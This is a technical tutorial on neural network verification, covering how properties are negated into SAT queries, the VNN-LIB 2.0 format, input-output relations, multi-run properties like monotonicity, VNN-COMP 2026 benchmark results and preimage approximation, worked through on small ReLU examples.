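The first two assertions give the domain. The last one is that the output is zero or less, which is the opposite of the property. An input that makes all the assertions true is a counterexample, and the checker has to decide whether one exists. It returns SAT (satisfiable) if there is one, which means the property is false, and UNSAT if there is none, which proves the property. The smallest value of f on the domain is 0.75, so the right answer here is UNSAT.

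The query contains no weights, so we can submit the same text with the file for g, the network with the hidden dip. The right answer is then SAT, and x = −0.755, where the output is −0.25, is a counterexample.

This reversal confuses many newcomers, but it suits solvers for logical and linear constraints. They look for values that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "x is in the domain and the property fails", and a claim about every x doesn't have that form. A SAT answer also comes with an input that anyone can test. If we wrote the property itself in the last line, `(> Y[0] 0.0)`, the checker would look for an input with a positive output. It would return SAT for both f and g, since both are positive at x = 0, and we would learn nothing about the rest of the domain.

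Reversing a property also swaps "and" with "or". Local robustness is a conjunction, so its violation is a disjunction: some rival class scores at least as high as the right one. For classes A, B and C in that order, the assertion is:

```
(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

φ₂, by contrast, is a disjunction, so its negation is a conjunction. A violation requires "clear of conflict" to score at least as high as all four alternatives at once.

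Research papers differ on whether a property describes desired or undesirable behaviour. Liu and colleagues and Bunel and colleagues use "property" for the desired behaviour. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use φ for the undesirable behaviour, so an input that satisfies φ is a counterexample to the desired behaviour. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, also specify unsafe outputs, and reduce every common query to a network with one output that is unsafe when positive. That output is a margin with its sign reversed. A reader has to know which convention a paper uses before interpreting SAT as good or bad.

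### What version 2.0 of the format fixed

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB consisted of assertions alone. By convention, names beginning with X stood for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) identify several problems with this version. It had no formal syntax, so developers wrote solvers that accepted incompatible versions of the language. It also had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a query into a mathematical question, so nobody could prove that a solver answered the question the user had asked. Users could not specify number types, and could describe only one network, with one input array and one output array.

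Version 2.0 has a complete grammar and requires users to declare the network before making assertions about it. Each declaration gives the shape of the input and output, so software can reject references to elements that do not exist. It can also reject comparisons between different number types. A query can now include several networks or refer to values in hidden layers.

The semantics were harder to define, because the meaning of a query depends on a network stored elsewhere. ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must supply, including its number types and the mathematical function that each stored network computes. They define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. Given the networks, the exact meaning of a query is whether some assignment of values to the inputs makes every assertion true. A new version of ONNX requires a new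 description of ONNX but leaves VNN-LIB unchanged. To check that their definitions fit together, they wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The definitions make the query precise, but its answer still depends on an accurate description of what ONNX does.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the standard in December 2025, before the paper came out, along with ready-made parsers, the programs that read a query into a solver. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, every benchmark in that year's main track had a version in the new format. The tools could read most of these and fell back on version 1.0 for anything they could not read.

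### Answers and errors

A checker can return "proved", "violated" or "unknown". "Unknown" covers every case in which it stops without a decision, including running out of time or memory. It is never a wrong answer, so there are only two ways to be wrong:

| Checker's answer | Property is true | Property is false |
|---|---|---|
| Proved (UNSAT) | Correct | False proof |
| Violated (SAT) | False alarm | Correct |

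A checker is *sound* if it never gives a false proof. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a genuine counterexample. Listing the segments of f and evaluating their ends is both sound and complete. Testing 41 points and reporting "proved" if all pass is unsound, as g shows. Reporting "unknown" instead makes the test sound, but it can then never prove anything.

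A program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound, so soundness alone is a weak recommendation. Completeness guarantees a definite answer only if the program has enough time. The method behind Reluplex is complete, but the program timed out on φ₇.

False alarms usually come from approximation. For example, the five-point grid with L = 4 gave f a lower bound of only −0.25, and a checker that answered "violated" because of that bound would be wrong. Running the network on the reported counterexample exposes a false alarm, but there is no equally easy test for a false proof.

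The competition's rules reflect this difference. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. A tool would gain by guessing only if it were right more than 93.75 per cent of the time (150/160).

"Sound" also has a narrower and a broader meaning. Liu and colleagues call a method sound if it never gives a false proof, and count the absence of false alarms as part of completeness. Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is sound in the sense that both its SAT and its UNSAT answers are correct. A checker that sometimes raised false alarms could therefore be sound by the first definition but not the second. Both definitions fit a method on paper better than a program because, as Zhou and colleagues note, a program built on a sound method can still contain bugs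 that lead to false proofs.

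## Properties that relate an output to its own input

The property "f(x) is at least x" compares the output with its own input, whereas every earlier property of f compared the output with fixed numbers (above zero, at least 0.75, between 0 and 2). The lower bound on f(x) therefore changes with x. An output of −0.9 would satisfy the property at x = −1 but not at x = 1.

### What "input-output relation" means

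The natural name for such a property is "input-output relation", but much of the literature uses the phrase more loosely. Liu and colleagues call any statement of the form "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y" an input-output relationship, and *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (2022) takes the phrase from them. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) apply it to any pairing of a condition on the input with a condition on the output. In each case, the condition on the output is the same for every x in the domain. The input determines only whether that condition applies, so these are output properties.

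Albarghouthi's textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), uses the phrase differently, to mean the set of all pairs (x, f(x)). For a network that computes x + 1, this is every pair (a, a + 1). The set describes what the network does without requiring anything of it. *Learn NNV in 3 Minutes* treats "the input-output relation" as a separate research topic. It also mentions another kind of property, which concerns the inputs that lead to a given output.

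In the strict sense, a network satisfies an input-output relation on X if:

for every x in X, φ(x, f(x)) is true.

The set of acceptable outputs can vary with the input x. For "f(x) is at least x", the set contains every number from x upwards. If the set is the same for every x, the relation reduces to an output property.

A property relates an output to its own input if it concerns a single run of the network and the acceptable outputs vary with the input. Local robustness does not qualify, because its reference input x₀ is fixed throughout the query, and so are the acceptable outputs. Monotonicity, the property that a larger input never gives a smaller output, is also excluded because it compares two runs.

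Albarghouthi describes a real example of such a relation, from work by Chongli Qin and colleagues. A network receives the state of a pendulum and predicts its state one time step later. A pendulum's total energy should never rise, so the predicted state must not have more energy than the current one. No fixed limit on the output's energy would work for every starting state, because a limit high enough for a pendulum in full swing would allow one almost at rest to speed up on its own.

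Controllers also need properties that relate outputs to inputs, because which outputs are safe depends on the input. *Vehicle* (2024), a paper on a specification tool of the same name, gives the example of a car driving along a straight road 6 units wide in a shifting crosswind. Its controller reads the current and previous measurements of the car's sideways position and sets its sideways speed. A speed that brings the car back from the left edge would take it off the road at the right edge. An earlier paper on the tool, *Vehicle* (2022), writes the safety condition as a function of the input. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, proved the two resulting queries in about 20 seconds on a laptop. A proof assistant checks the rest of the proof, which uses ordinary mathematics to show that the car never leaves the road if the wind and the sensor error stay within stated limits.

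### Why the output range is not enough

The exact output range of f on [−1, 1] is 0.75 to 1.75. A checker that uses only this range cannot prove that f(x) is at least x, because it must allow for the smallest output occurring with the largest input, which would make f(x) − x equal to 0.75 − 1 = −0.25.

The property is nevertheless true. Subtracting x changes the slope of each segment of f but not where the segment ends, so four evaluations again settle the matter:

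| x | f(x) | f(x) − x |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The minimum of f(x) − x is 0.75, at x = 1. (The minimum of f is also 0.75, by coincidence.) The estimate of −0.25 combined an output from the left of the domain with an input from the right, but f never gives that output for that input.

A more accurate range would not help, since this one is already exact. Consider the mirror image of f:

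k(x) = f(−x) = ReLU(1 − 2x) − ReLU(−2x) + 0.75

On [−1, 1], k has the same output range as f, but the relation fails for k at every x above 0.75. For example, k(1) = 0.75, which is less than 1. A proof that the relation holds for f therefore cannot rely only on the domain and output range, which don't show which input produces each output.

The previous section had a milder case of this problem, in which the separate ranges of two class scores were not enough to determine which class scored higher. Comparing ranges is still sound, and it can prove a property when the ranges do not overlap. For example, it proves that f(x) is at least x − 0.5, because the smallest output is 0.75 and x − 0.5 never exceeds 0.5.

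### Passing the input through to the output

To verify a relation between a network's input x and its output f(x), we can build a network F that returns both. The relation is then a property of F's output, so the methods for output properties apply. If the relation is a linear inequality, one more neuron can compute its margin. For example, the margin of f(x) ≥ x is f(x) − x.

Some checkers accept only networks in which each layer reads the layer before it, so x has to get through a layer of ReLUs unchanged. A ReLU would turn a negative x into zero. On [−1, 1], however, x + 1 is never negative, so x = ReLU(x + 1) − 1. Substituting this gives:

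f(x) − x = ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1.75

At x = 1 this is 3 − 2 − 2 + 1.75 = 0.75, as in the table. The relation is now "the output of this network is at least zero", and expressing it this way takes one extra neuron. The new ReLU is never inactive inside the domain, so it adds no cases to check.

The constant 1 works because −1 is the lowest input. If the lowest input were −2, the formula would need to be ReLU(x + 2) − 2. In a deeper network, each hidden layer needs an extra neuron to pass the value on, unless the file format and the checker support skip connections, which carry a value past intermediate layers. The number of extra neurons depends more on the relation than on the size of the input. If the relation uses one weighted sum of the inputs, the network can compute that sum at the start and carry a single number forward, even when the input is an image with thousands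 of pixels.

Passing the input through does not guarantee a proof, because a checker can still lose the pairing between input and output inside the larger network. Suppose it bounds each neuron separately. Over the domain, the three ReLUs range over [0, 3], [0, 2] and [0, 2], so the lower bound on the output is 0 − 2 − 2 + 1.75 = −2.25, much worse than the −0.25 from the exact range.

Bounds written in terms of x do far better. ReLU(2x + 1) is at least 2x + 1 everywhere, and ReLU(2x) is at most x + 1 on [−1, 1], because its graph lies on or below the straight line joining its two endpoints. Therefore:

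f(x) ≥ (2x + 1) − (x + 1) + 0.75 = x + 0.75

So f(x) − x is at least 0.75, which is its exact minimum. The x on the right-hand side cancels the x that the relation subtracts. The two could not cancel if the checker had already replaced x with the interval [−1, 1].

### Cutting the domain into cells

The other remedy leaves the network alone and splits the domain. Two output properties are enough for f:

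- f(x) is at least 0.7 for every x in [−1, 0.7].
- f(x) is at least 1 for every x in [0.7, 1].

In each cell, the output must be at least as large as the cell's largest input, and therefore at least as large as every input there. The minimum of f is 0.75 on the left cell and 1.75 on the right, so both properties hold, with margins of 0.05 and 0.75. Any cut between −0.375 and 0.75 works, not only 0.7.

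The two queries are stricter than the relation, so a query may fail even though the relation holds. With a single cell, for example, f would have to be at least 1 on the whole of [−1, 1]. The input x = −1 is a counterexample, because f(−1) = 0.75, but it satisfies the relation by a wide margin. A user therefore has to test any counterexample against the original relation, and split the cell again if the relation holds there.

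Using cells gives an exact answer when the acceptable outputs are the same throughout each cell. Taken together, the aircraft properties in the previous section roughly fit this description. The acceptable advice depends on where the intruder is, but each query covers a region with a single requirement.

When the acceptable outputs vary continuously, the number of cells depends on the margin by which f satisfies the relation. For "f(x) is at least x", cells no wider than 0.75 always suffice, because f(x) exceeds x by at least 0.75 and no input is more than 0.75 below the top of its cell. A tighter relation needs many more cells. Between −0.5 and 0, f(x) equals 2x + 1.75. Suppose we want to prove only that f stays within 0.1 of this line. The line rises by 2w across a cell of width w, so a fixed output range can guarantee the tolerance only if 2w is at most 0.1. The cells can then be no wider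 than 0.05, so we need ten of them to cover the interval.

With four inputs that each have a slope of 2 and vary over an interval of length 0.5, the rise across a cell is the sum of the rises along the four inputs. Equal-sided cells would have to be 0.0125 wide, so there would be 40 along each input and 40⁴ = 2,560,000 in total. If the tolerance is zero, no finite number of cells is enough, even with one input. Passing the input through takes one query in each of these cases, though that query may be hard.

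Splitting the input domain into cells has an advantage when the relation involves functions that the checker does not support. To prove that f(x) is at least sin x, a user can compute the maximum of the sine on each cell and give the checker only that number. Cells also suit networks that replace look-up tables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes learned indexes, networks that help a database find its records. Their specification lists input intervals, each paired with an interval that the output must stay inside.

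### Three benchmarks that work around the problem

In LinearizeNN, one of the competition's benchmarks, the verifier must check whether a network's output stays close to a sloping line, as in the example above. The network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The first part of the network turns these into an image, and the rest turns the image into a steering command.

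To analyse such a controller in continuous time, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, replace it with a set of linear models, each for one region of the inputs. They fit each model to the network's predictions by linear regression and add an uncertainty band around it. The simpler system is a safe stand-in only if the network's output stays inside the band at every input in the region, including those that the regression never used. In the benchmark, the condition for each region is:

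Ax + b + U₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U₂

Here A and b define the linear model, and U₁ and U₂ are the lower and upper limits of the band. Both limits on f(x) depend on x, so this is a relation in the strict sense. The benchmark's proposers say they changed the network because of the limitations of VNN-LIB. They added a skip connection that copies the inputs to the output, then a linear layer that computes the equation for each local model. They therefore used both remedies. The cells keep each linear model accurate, and passing the input through avoids the millions of cells that fixed ranges might require.

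Nine tools solved all 60 queries, reporting 59 as true and one as false, although one of the nine, SobolBox, relies on sampling and so does not prove anything. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that computes bounds without splitting the query, solved only 15. Standard methods could therefore handle the relation, but most of the queries needed more than a simple bound computation.

The cGAN benchmark tests an image generator that receives a requested distance and some random numbers, and should produce an image showing that distance. A second network takes the image and estimates the distance it shows. Ideally the estimate would match the request, which is a relation between output and input. The benchmark instead uses the method of cells with a single cell, restricting the request to a small range and requiring the estimate to stay within a slightly larger range with the same centre.

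To see how much this loses, suppose the request lies within r of the centre and the estimate must lie within R of it, where R > r. If the property holds, the request and the estimate differ by at most R + r. Conversely, a network whose estimates are always within R − r of the request is sure to pass. With r = 0.1 and R = 0.15, a network is sure to pass if its error is never more than 0.05, but passing only proves that its error is at most 0.25. A generator that ignored the request and always drew the central distance would pass this query, though it would fail another one centred far enough away.

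The best tools settled 20 of the 21 cGAN queries, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12. In each counterexample, the estimated distance differs from the requested distance by more than R − r. The counterexamples don't show whether the generator or the network that estimates the distance is at fault, because the query checks the two networks together.

In ml4acopf, the relation comes from physics. The network receives the electricity demand across a power grid and predicts a solution to the optimal power flow problem, including how much each generator should produce. The prediction has to satisfy four kinds of constraint. Three are limits on generator output, voltage, and the power flow in each line, and these can be checked from the prediction alone because the line flows are calculated from it. The fourth, power balance, relates the output to the input because the net power at each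 point in the grid depends on the demand there.

The proposers added a second part to the network that calculates how far the prediction violates each constraint, and the property is that the worst violation stays within a tolerance. This part uses squares, sines and cosines, and it is inside the network because VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 68 of the 69 queries. NeuralSAT, PyRAT and NNV solved all of LinearizeNN but only 48, 40 and 19 of the queries here. The curved functions are a likely cause of the lower scores, but these networks also have between 22 and 402 inputs, compared with four in LinearizeNN.

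### A difference of logic or of tools?

Logically, the distinction between output properties and input-output relations depends on where we decide the network ends. An output property is a relation whose condition ignores x, and a relation between x and f(x) is an output property of a network that returns both. For linear relations, the conversion adds only a few neurons that never change state, so it does not make the worst case harder.

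The mirror-image example shows that the distinction is not only a matter of presentation, because the set of outputs is enough to check an output property but not, in general, a relation between input and output. This matters for methods that compute only the output set, which Liu and colleagues list as one of the standard kinds of result. It matters much less for methods that keep x and f(x) as unknowns in one system of inequalities, because they can add the relation to the system.

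*PEREGRiNN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) defines the verification problem with joint constraints of the form h(x, f(x)) ≤ 0, alongside separate constraints on inputs and outputs. The constraints describe a violation, so for the property f(x) > x, which is violated when f(x) ≤ x, the function h is f(x) − x. The paper requires h to be convex (bowl-shaped or flat), which allows every linear relation but excludes the pendulum's energy condition. All 300 of its test queries were about local robustness, so none used the joint constraints.

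Problem statements with separate input and output conditions are still common. The one in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, does not allow a condition that involves both x and f(x). DNNV describes its constraints as covering the inputs and outputs jointly, but the layers it adds take only the network's outputs as input.

VNN-LIB 2.0 removes most of the need for workarounds. After the same declaration as before, the query for "f(x) is at least x" is:

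```
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (< Y[0] X[0]))
```

The right answer is UNSAT for f and SAT for its mirror image k, with x = 1 as a counterexample.

Sources disagree about whether version 1.0 could already do this. The competition report says that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, whereas Roy and colleagues say that both versions have the same comparisons and arithmetic operations. The most likely explanation is that version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so users could rely only on what the tools accepted.

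Some tools now do the conversion themselves. Agate, which first entered the competition in 2026, merges the network and the specification into a single model, although at the time it could not read a strict inequality like the one above. PyRAT's developers extended it to handle relations written in version 2.0, using bounds that track how values depend on each other.

Writing the relation in the query also leaves the network file unchanged. Roy and colleagues object to merging several networks before verification because the checker then examines a different file from the one used in practice. The same objection applies to adding a skip connection, and more strongly to adding a block of physics, where a wrong sign would lead to a valid proof of the wrong relation. The new format cannot always avoid such additions because it supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which are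 enough for the pendulum's energy but not for the sines and cosines of a power grid.

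## Properties of several runs, and questions that start from the output

A single run of a network can refute "f(x) is at least x", but refuting monotonicity takes at least two, because monotonicity relates the outputs at different inputs. An output of 1.75 at x = 0.3, for example, can violate monotonicity only in combination with another output. Computer scientists call properties that compare runs hyperproperties. A hyperproperty that a pair of runs can refute, such as monotonicity, is called a two-safety property.

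Several useful properties are of this kind. Each of the following must hold for every pair of inputs x and x′ in the domain, or for equivalence, every single input x:

- Monotonicity: if x′ ≥ x, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).
- Limited change: if |x′ − x| ≤ ε, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ.
- Equal treatment: if x′ and x agree in every unprotected attribute, then class(x′) = class(x).
- Global robustness: if |x′ − x| ≤ ε, then class(x′) = class(x).
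- Equivalence of two networks: |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ δ.

With many inputs, |x′ − x| usually means the largest change in any one input, and monotonicity usually concerns one chosen input while the others stay the same. Equal treatment is a narrow test of fairness. It compares people who differ only in the protected attribute, so a network that uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity can pass.

Global robustness extends local robustness from one reference input to the whole domain. A classifier that uses two classes on a connected domain can't satisfy it in the form above, because inputs on opposite sides of the border between the classes can be arbitrarily close together. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) therefore requires every nearby x′ to get the same class as x only if the network's confidence at x is above a threshold. Confidence is the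 largest of the class probabilities that the network computes from its scores. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) found that this condition can still fail for networks that seem secure. Their weaker version requires the same class only when the network is confident at both inputs, which suits a system that refers doubtful cases to a person.

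### Running copies side by side

Two copies of a network, placed side by side, form one larger network:

F(x, x′) = (f(x), f(x′))

No connections run between the copies, so each layer's table of weights contains the original table twice and zeros elsewhere. A property of two runs of f is now an output property of F, and one more neuron can compute the difference f(x′) − f(x).

For monotonicity of the running example, write x′ as x + d. The property is that

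f(x + d) − f(x) ≥ 0

for every d ≥ 0 with x and x + d both in [−1, 1]. The input now has two dimensions, x and d, and the domain is a triangle. The combined network has four ReLUs and 16 possible activation patterns, six of which occur. In general, a second copy raises the worst case from 2ⁿ patterns to 4ⁿ.

Some properties need fewer than twice the inputs because the copies share some or all of them. The copies share every unprotected attribute for equal treatment and the whole input for equivalence. The functions f and g from the one-dimensional example agree at all 41 sampled points, but an equivalence check with a tolerance of 0.5 has the counterexample x = −0.755, where they differ by 1.

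*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* checks whether image networks are nearly equivalent to their "circuits", small parts of a network that researchers think are responsible for some behaviour. The method stacks the full network with a copy in which everything outside the circuit is held at constant values, and feeds both the same input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks that the two outputs stay within δ of each other over a whole region of inputs. Other methods had chosen circuits by comparing outputs on samples, and those circuits stopped matching the full network after tiny changes to the input.

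### Keeping track of the difference

The running example is monotone because its three segments have slopes of 0, 2 and 0. A checker that bounds the two copies separately cannot prove this. Each copy's output ranges from 0.75 to 1.75, so the best lower bound it can prove on the difference is 0.75 − 1.75 = −1.

Cutting the triangle into smaller cells does not solve the problem. The true minimum is zero, which f reaches whenever d = 0, so any looseness in the lower bound there makes it negative. In any cell that includes d = 0 and a range of x values between −0.5 and 0, the output of each copy varies, so bounding the copies separately gives a negative bound however small the cell is.

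It helps to bound the difference directly. The first hidden neuron's weighted sum is 2x + 1 in one copy and 2(x + d) + 1 in the other. The bias cancels, leaving a difference of 2d. A ReLU never decreases and never has a slope above 1, so this neuron's output rises by between 0 and 2d. The same is true of the second neuron, whose output f subtracts. Therefore:

f(x + d) − f(x) ≥ 0 − 2d = −2d

This bound is exact at d = 0 but negative everywhere else. Three cases complete the proof:

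- If x + d ≤ 0, the second neuron is inactive in both copies. Only the first can change, and it can only rise.
- If x ≥ −0.5, the first neuron is active in both copies and rises by exactly 2d, while the second rises by at most 2d.
- Otherwise, x < −0.5 and x + d > 0. Both neurons are inactive in the first copy and active in the second, so f rises by 2(x + d) + 1 − 2(x + d) = 1.

The proof needs both the splitting and the tracking. With separate bounds, the first case would still give −1.

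### Methods for larger networks

RaVeN is one of the tools that track differences through a whole network. As Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, RaVeN starts from the largest allowed difference between the two inputs, multiplies it by each layer's weights, and bounds the effect of each ReLU. It also keeps ordinary bounds for each copy of the network, which sometimes determine a ReLU's effect on the difference. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum is negative in both copies, both outputs are zero and so is their difference.

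SABRE, a tool by Fukuda and colleagues, also splits the problem, but on the sign of a difference. Suppose that x and x′ differ by at most 0.1, and we want to know how much f can change. Each weighted sum changes by at most 0.2 either way. If a checker records only this range for each ReLU, it must allow for the two ReLUs moving in opposite directions, so its limit on the change in f is 0.4. If it treats x′ ≥ x and x′ ≤ x as separate cases, both ReLUs move in the same direction in each case, and the limit falls to 0.2, which is exact. (RaVeN's bounds are sloping lines, which give 0.2 here without a split but leave gaps in larger networks.) In an example from the paper, splitting on the state of one neuron puts the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the sign of a difference raises the lower limit to −0.067.

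Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 limited-change problems, using aircraft networks and image classifiers. It solved more of them than methods that split on individual neurons, and it was faster. But SABRE is not complete, because even when the sign of a ReLU's input difference is known, its output difference can be anything between zero and that input difference. For instance, splitting on signs alone could not prove that f is monotone, because d ≥ 0 already fixes every sign, while the three cases above depend on the states of individual neurons.

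Athavale and colleagues use zonotopes to track differences between two copies of a network. A zonotope writes each value in the network as a centre plus a weighted sum of symbols, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. If two values share a symbol, it can cancel when one value is subtracted from the other. However, each ReLU whose state is uncertain adds a new symbol for the approximation error, and the errors in the two copies do not cancel. Their tool, TwoSafe, therefore keeps a third zonotope for the difference.

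The idea comes from VeryDiff, a tool that compares two networks on the same input. If the networks' weights in some layer are W₁ and W₂, and the values that reach the layer are x and y, then, leaving out the biases:

W₁x − W₂y = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y

Both terms on the right are small if the networks have similar weights and their values have stayed close so far. Subtracting separate bounds on W₁x and W₂y would not make use of these similarities. In TwoSafe the two networks are the same, so the second term is zero.

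According to Athavale and colleagues, the earlier solver for confidence-based robustness could handle 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe handled a network with 500 ReLUs, another with six layers of 50, and inputs of up to 561 numbers. The test networks included one that classifies particles at CERN and another that recognises human activity from wearable sensors. These networks are still tiny compared with those used for local robustness, where the competition includes one with 138 million parameters. Athavale and colleagues also checked the core of TwoSafe's soundness proof with the proof assistant Isabelle.

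Some properties compare more than two runs. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that makes a classifier wrong on many images. Suppose the same change d, between −1 and 1, is applied to two images, and a checker has proved lower bounds of 0.2 + d and 0.2 − d on their margins. Each bound can fall to −0.8, so each image might be misclassified for some d. But the two bounds always add up to 0.4, so at least one margin is positive, and no single d can cause both images to be misclassified.

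RACoon, from *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024), adjusts the bounds for several runs together so that they combine well, whereas the usual alternative makes each run's bounds as tight as possible separately. RABBit adds branch and bound for universal perturbations, but Fukuda and colleagues point out that it splits on individual neurons and so makes less use of the relationship between runs.

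### Declaring copies in VNN-LIB 2.0

With version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, users had to merge the copies into one file beforehand. In version 2.0, the monotonicity query for f is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  X2 real [1])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X2[0] 1.0))
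(assert (<= X[0] X2[0]))
(assert (< Y2[0] Y[0]))
```

The first three assertions keep both inputs in [−1, 1] and put them in order. The last describes a violation, in which the larger input gives the smaller output. The right answer for f is UNSAT. For g it is SAT, with a counterexample such as the inputs −0.76 and −0.755, where the outputs are 0.75 and −0.25.

The line `(equal-to f)` means that both declarations refer to the same network file, not just to files that compute the same function. The alternative, `isomorphic-to`, is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). Roy and colleagues require isomorphic networks to have inputs and outputs of the same shape. They allow different number types, but an assertion cannot compare values of different types.

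These declarations let a solver reuse its work. If two equal networks have the same input domain, any bound the solver computes for a neuron in one copy also holds in the other. Bounds do not carry over directly between isomorphic networks, because their weights differ, but the declaration identifies corresponding neurons, so the solver can track the differences between them. Roy and colleagues expect a drastic gain in efficiency. With a merged file, the solver would have to rediscover this structure.

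### Pairs of runs in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition included two benchmarks of this kind, based on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and available only in version 2.0. Each had 50 queries, with an average of about 100 seconds allowed for each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists these results:

| Tool | Isomorphic: proved | Isomorphic: violated | Monotonic: proved | Monotonic: violated |
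|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| NNV | no result | no result | 0 | 50 |

All 50 monotonicity properties were false, so the benchmark shows that tools can find a violating pair, but not how well they prove monotonicity. The isomorphic benchmark is more informative because most of its queries required a proof about two networks at once and the tools differed widely. The organisers had no description of either benchmark when they wrote the report, so it does not specify which inputs were supposed to raise which outputs, or how closely the isomorphic networks had to agree.

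NN4Sys gives better evidence about proving monotonicity. Some of its networks estimate how many records a database query will return, and others choose the quality of a video stream. Some of the verification queries require a larger input to produce a larger output, and others limit the prediction error. The results are not broken down by property, but α,β-CROWN proved all 194 queries, including those on monotonicity. Vibecheck proved 184, PyRAT 163 and NeuralSAT 121.

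Collins RUL tests networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Its monotonicity queries are local, meaning they start from one recorded set of sensor readings and shift it by 5 to 20 per cent. The output for the original readings is known, so one copy of the network is enough. Seven tools settled all 62 queries, proving 45 and refuting 17. These totals include robustness and if-then properties, so they don't show how many of the refuted properties concerned monotonicity.

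### From outputs back to inputs

All these queries start from a set of inputs. We can also start from a set of outputs Y and ask which inputs produce them. The answer is the preimage of Y:

{x in X : f(x) is in Y}

For the running example, let Y be the outputs above 1.25. On the middle segment, 2x + 1.75 is above 1.25 exactly when x is above −0.25. The output is never above 1.25 on the left segment and always above it on the right. The preimage of Y is therefore every x in the domain above −0.25, which is 62.5 per cent of the domain.

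Ordinary verification checks only whether the preimage of the unacceptable outputs is empty. Computing the whole preimage shows where all the failures are. For g, the preimage of the outputs at or below zero is the interval from −0.75625 to −0.75375, whereas a verifier might return only x = −0.755. A developer could use such a region to choose new training data or to decide when a backup controller should take over.

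This extra information is hard to compute. Marzari and colleagues note that computing exact preimages is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Deciding whether the formula has any solution is already NP-complete. For a ReLU network, the preimage can consist of a separate flat-sided region for each linear piece of the network, and there may be exponentially many pieces.

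### Inner and outer approximations

Most methods compute an approximation of the preimage. An inner approximation lies entirely inside the preimage, so every input in it gives an output in Y, but it may omit other inputs that do so. An outer approximation contains the whole preimage and possibly other inputs, so no input outside it gives an output in Y. We need an inner approximation of the safe set to identify inputs that are safe to use, and an outer approximation of the unsafe set to trigger a backup controller before every possible failure.

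Linear bounds on the network give both. The bound from the previous section, f(x) ≥ x + 0.75 on [−1, 1], guarantees that f(x) is above 1.25 when x is above 0.5. The inputs above 0.5 are therefore an inner approximation, but they cover only 40 per cent of the preimage. Splitting the domain at zero improves the approximation. To the right of zero, f(x) is 1.75, so every input qualifies. To the left, the second neuron is inactive and f(x) is at least 2x + 1.75, which is above 1.25 when x is above −0.25. Together, the qualifying inputs on the two sides are the exact preimage.

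For an outer approximation, we need an upper bound. On [−1, 1], ReLU(2x + 1) is at most 1.5x + 1.5, the line that joins its endpoints, and ReLU(2x) is at least zero. So f(x) is at most 1.5x + 2.25, and an output above 1.25 requires x to be above −0.667. We can now discard everything to the left of that point and draw a new, tighter line over the remaining interval:

| Interval of x | Upper bound on f(x) | Inputs that remain |
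|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1.5x + 2.25 | x > −0.667 |
| −0.667 to 1 | 1.8x + 1.95 | x > −0.389 |
| −0.389 to 1 | 2x + 1.75 | x > −0.25 |

In the last round the first neuron is always active, so its bound is exact, and so is the result.

INVPROP, which Suhas Kotha and colleagues published in 2023, also works backwards from a condition on the output to compute outer approximations. Marzari and colleagues judge that it scales too poorly to measure the size of a preimage. PREMAP, which builds on INVPROP, combines inner and outer approximations and uses them to decide where to split next. It returns a set of regions inside the preimage, and stops when they cover a chosen share of its volume. Every input in those regions provably gives an output in Y, but the share covered is estimated from random samples because calculating the true volume would take too much computation.

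### Estimates with a probabilistic guarantee

Marzari and colleagues also relax the guarantee on the regions themselves. Their method, RF-ProVe, runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains decision trees to separate inputs whose outputs are in Y from the rest. Each tree divides the domain into boxes. The method selects the boxes in which every sampled input has an output in Y, draws new samples from each, and keeps a box only if all the new outputs are in Y too.

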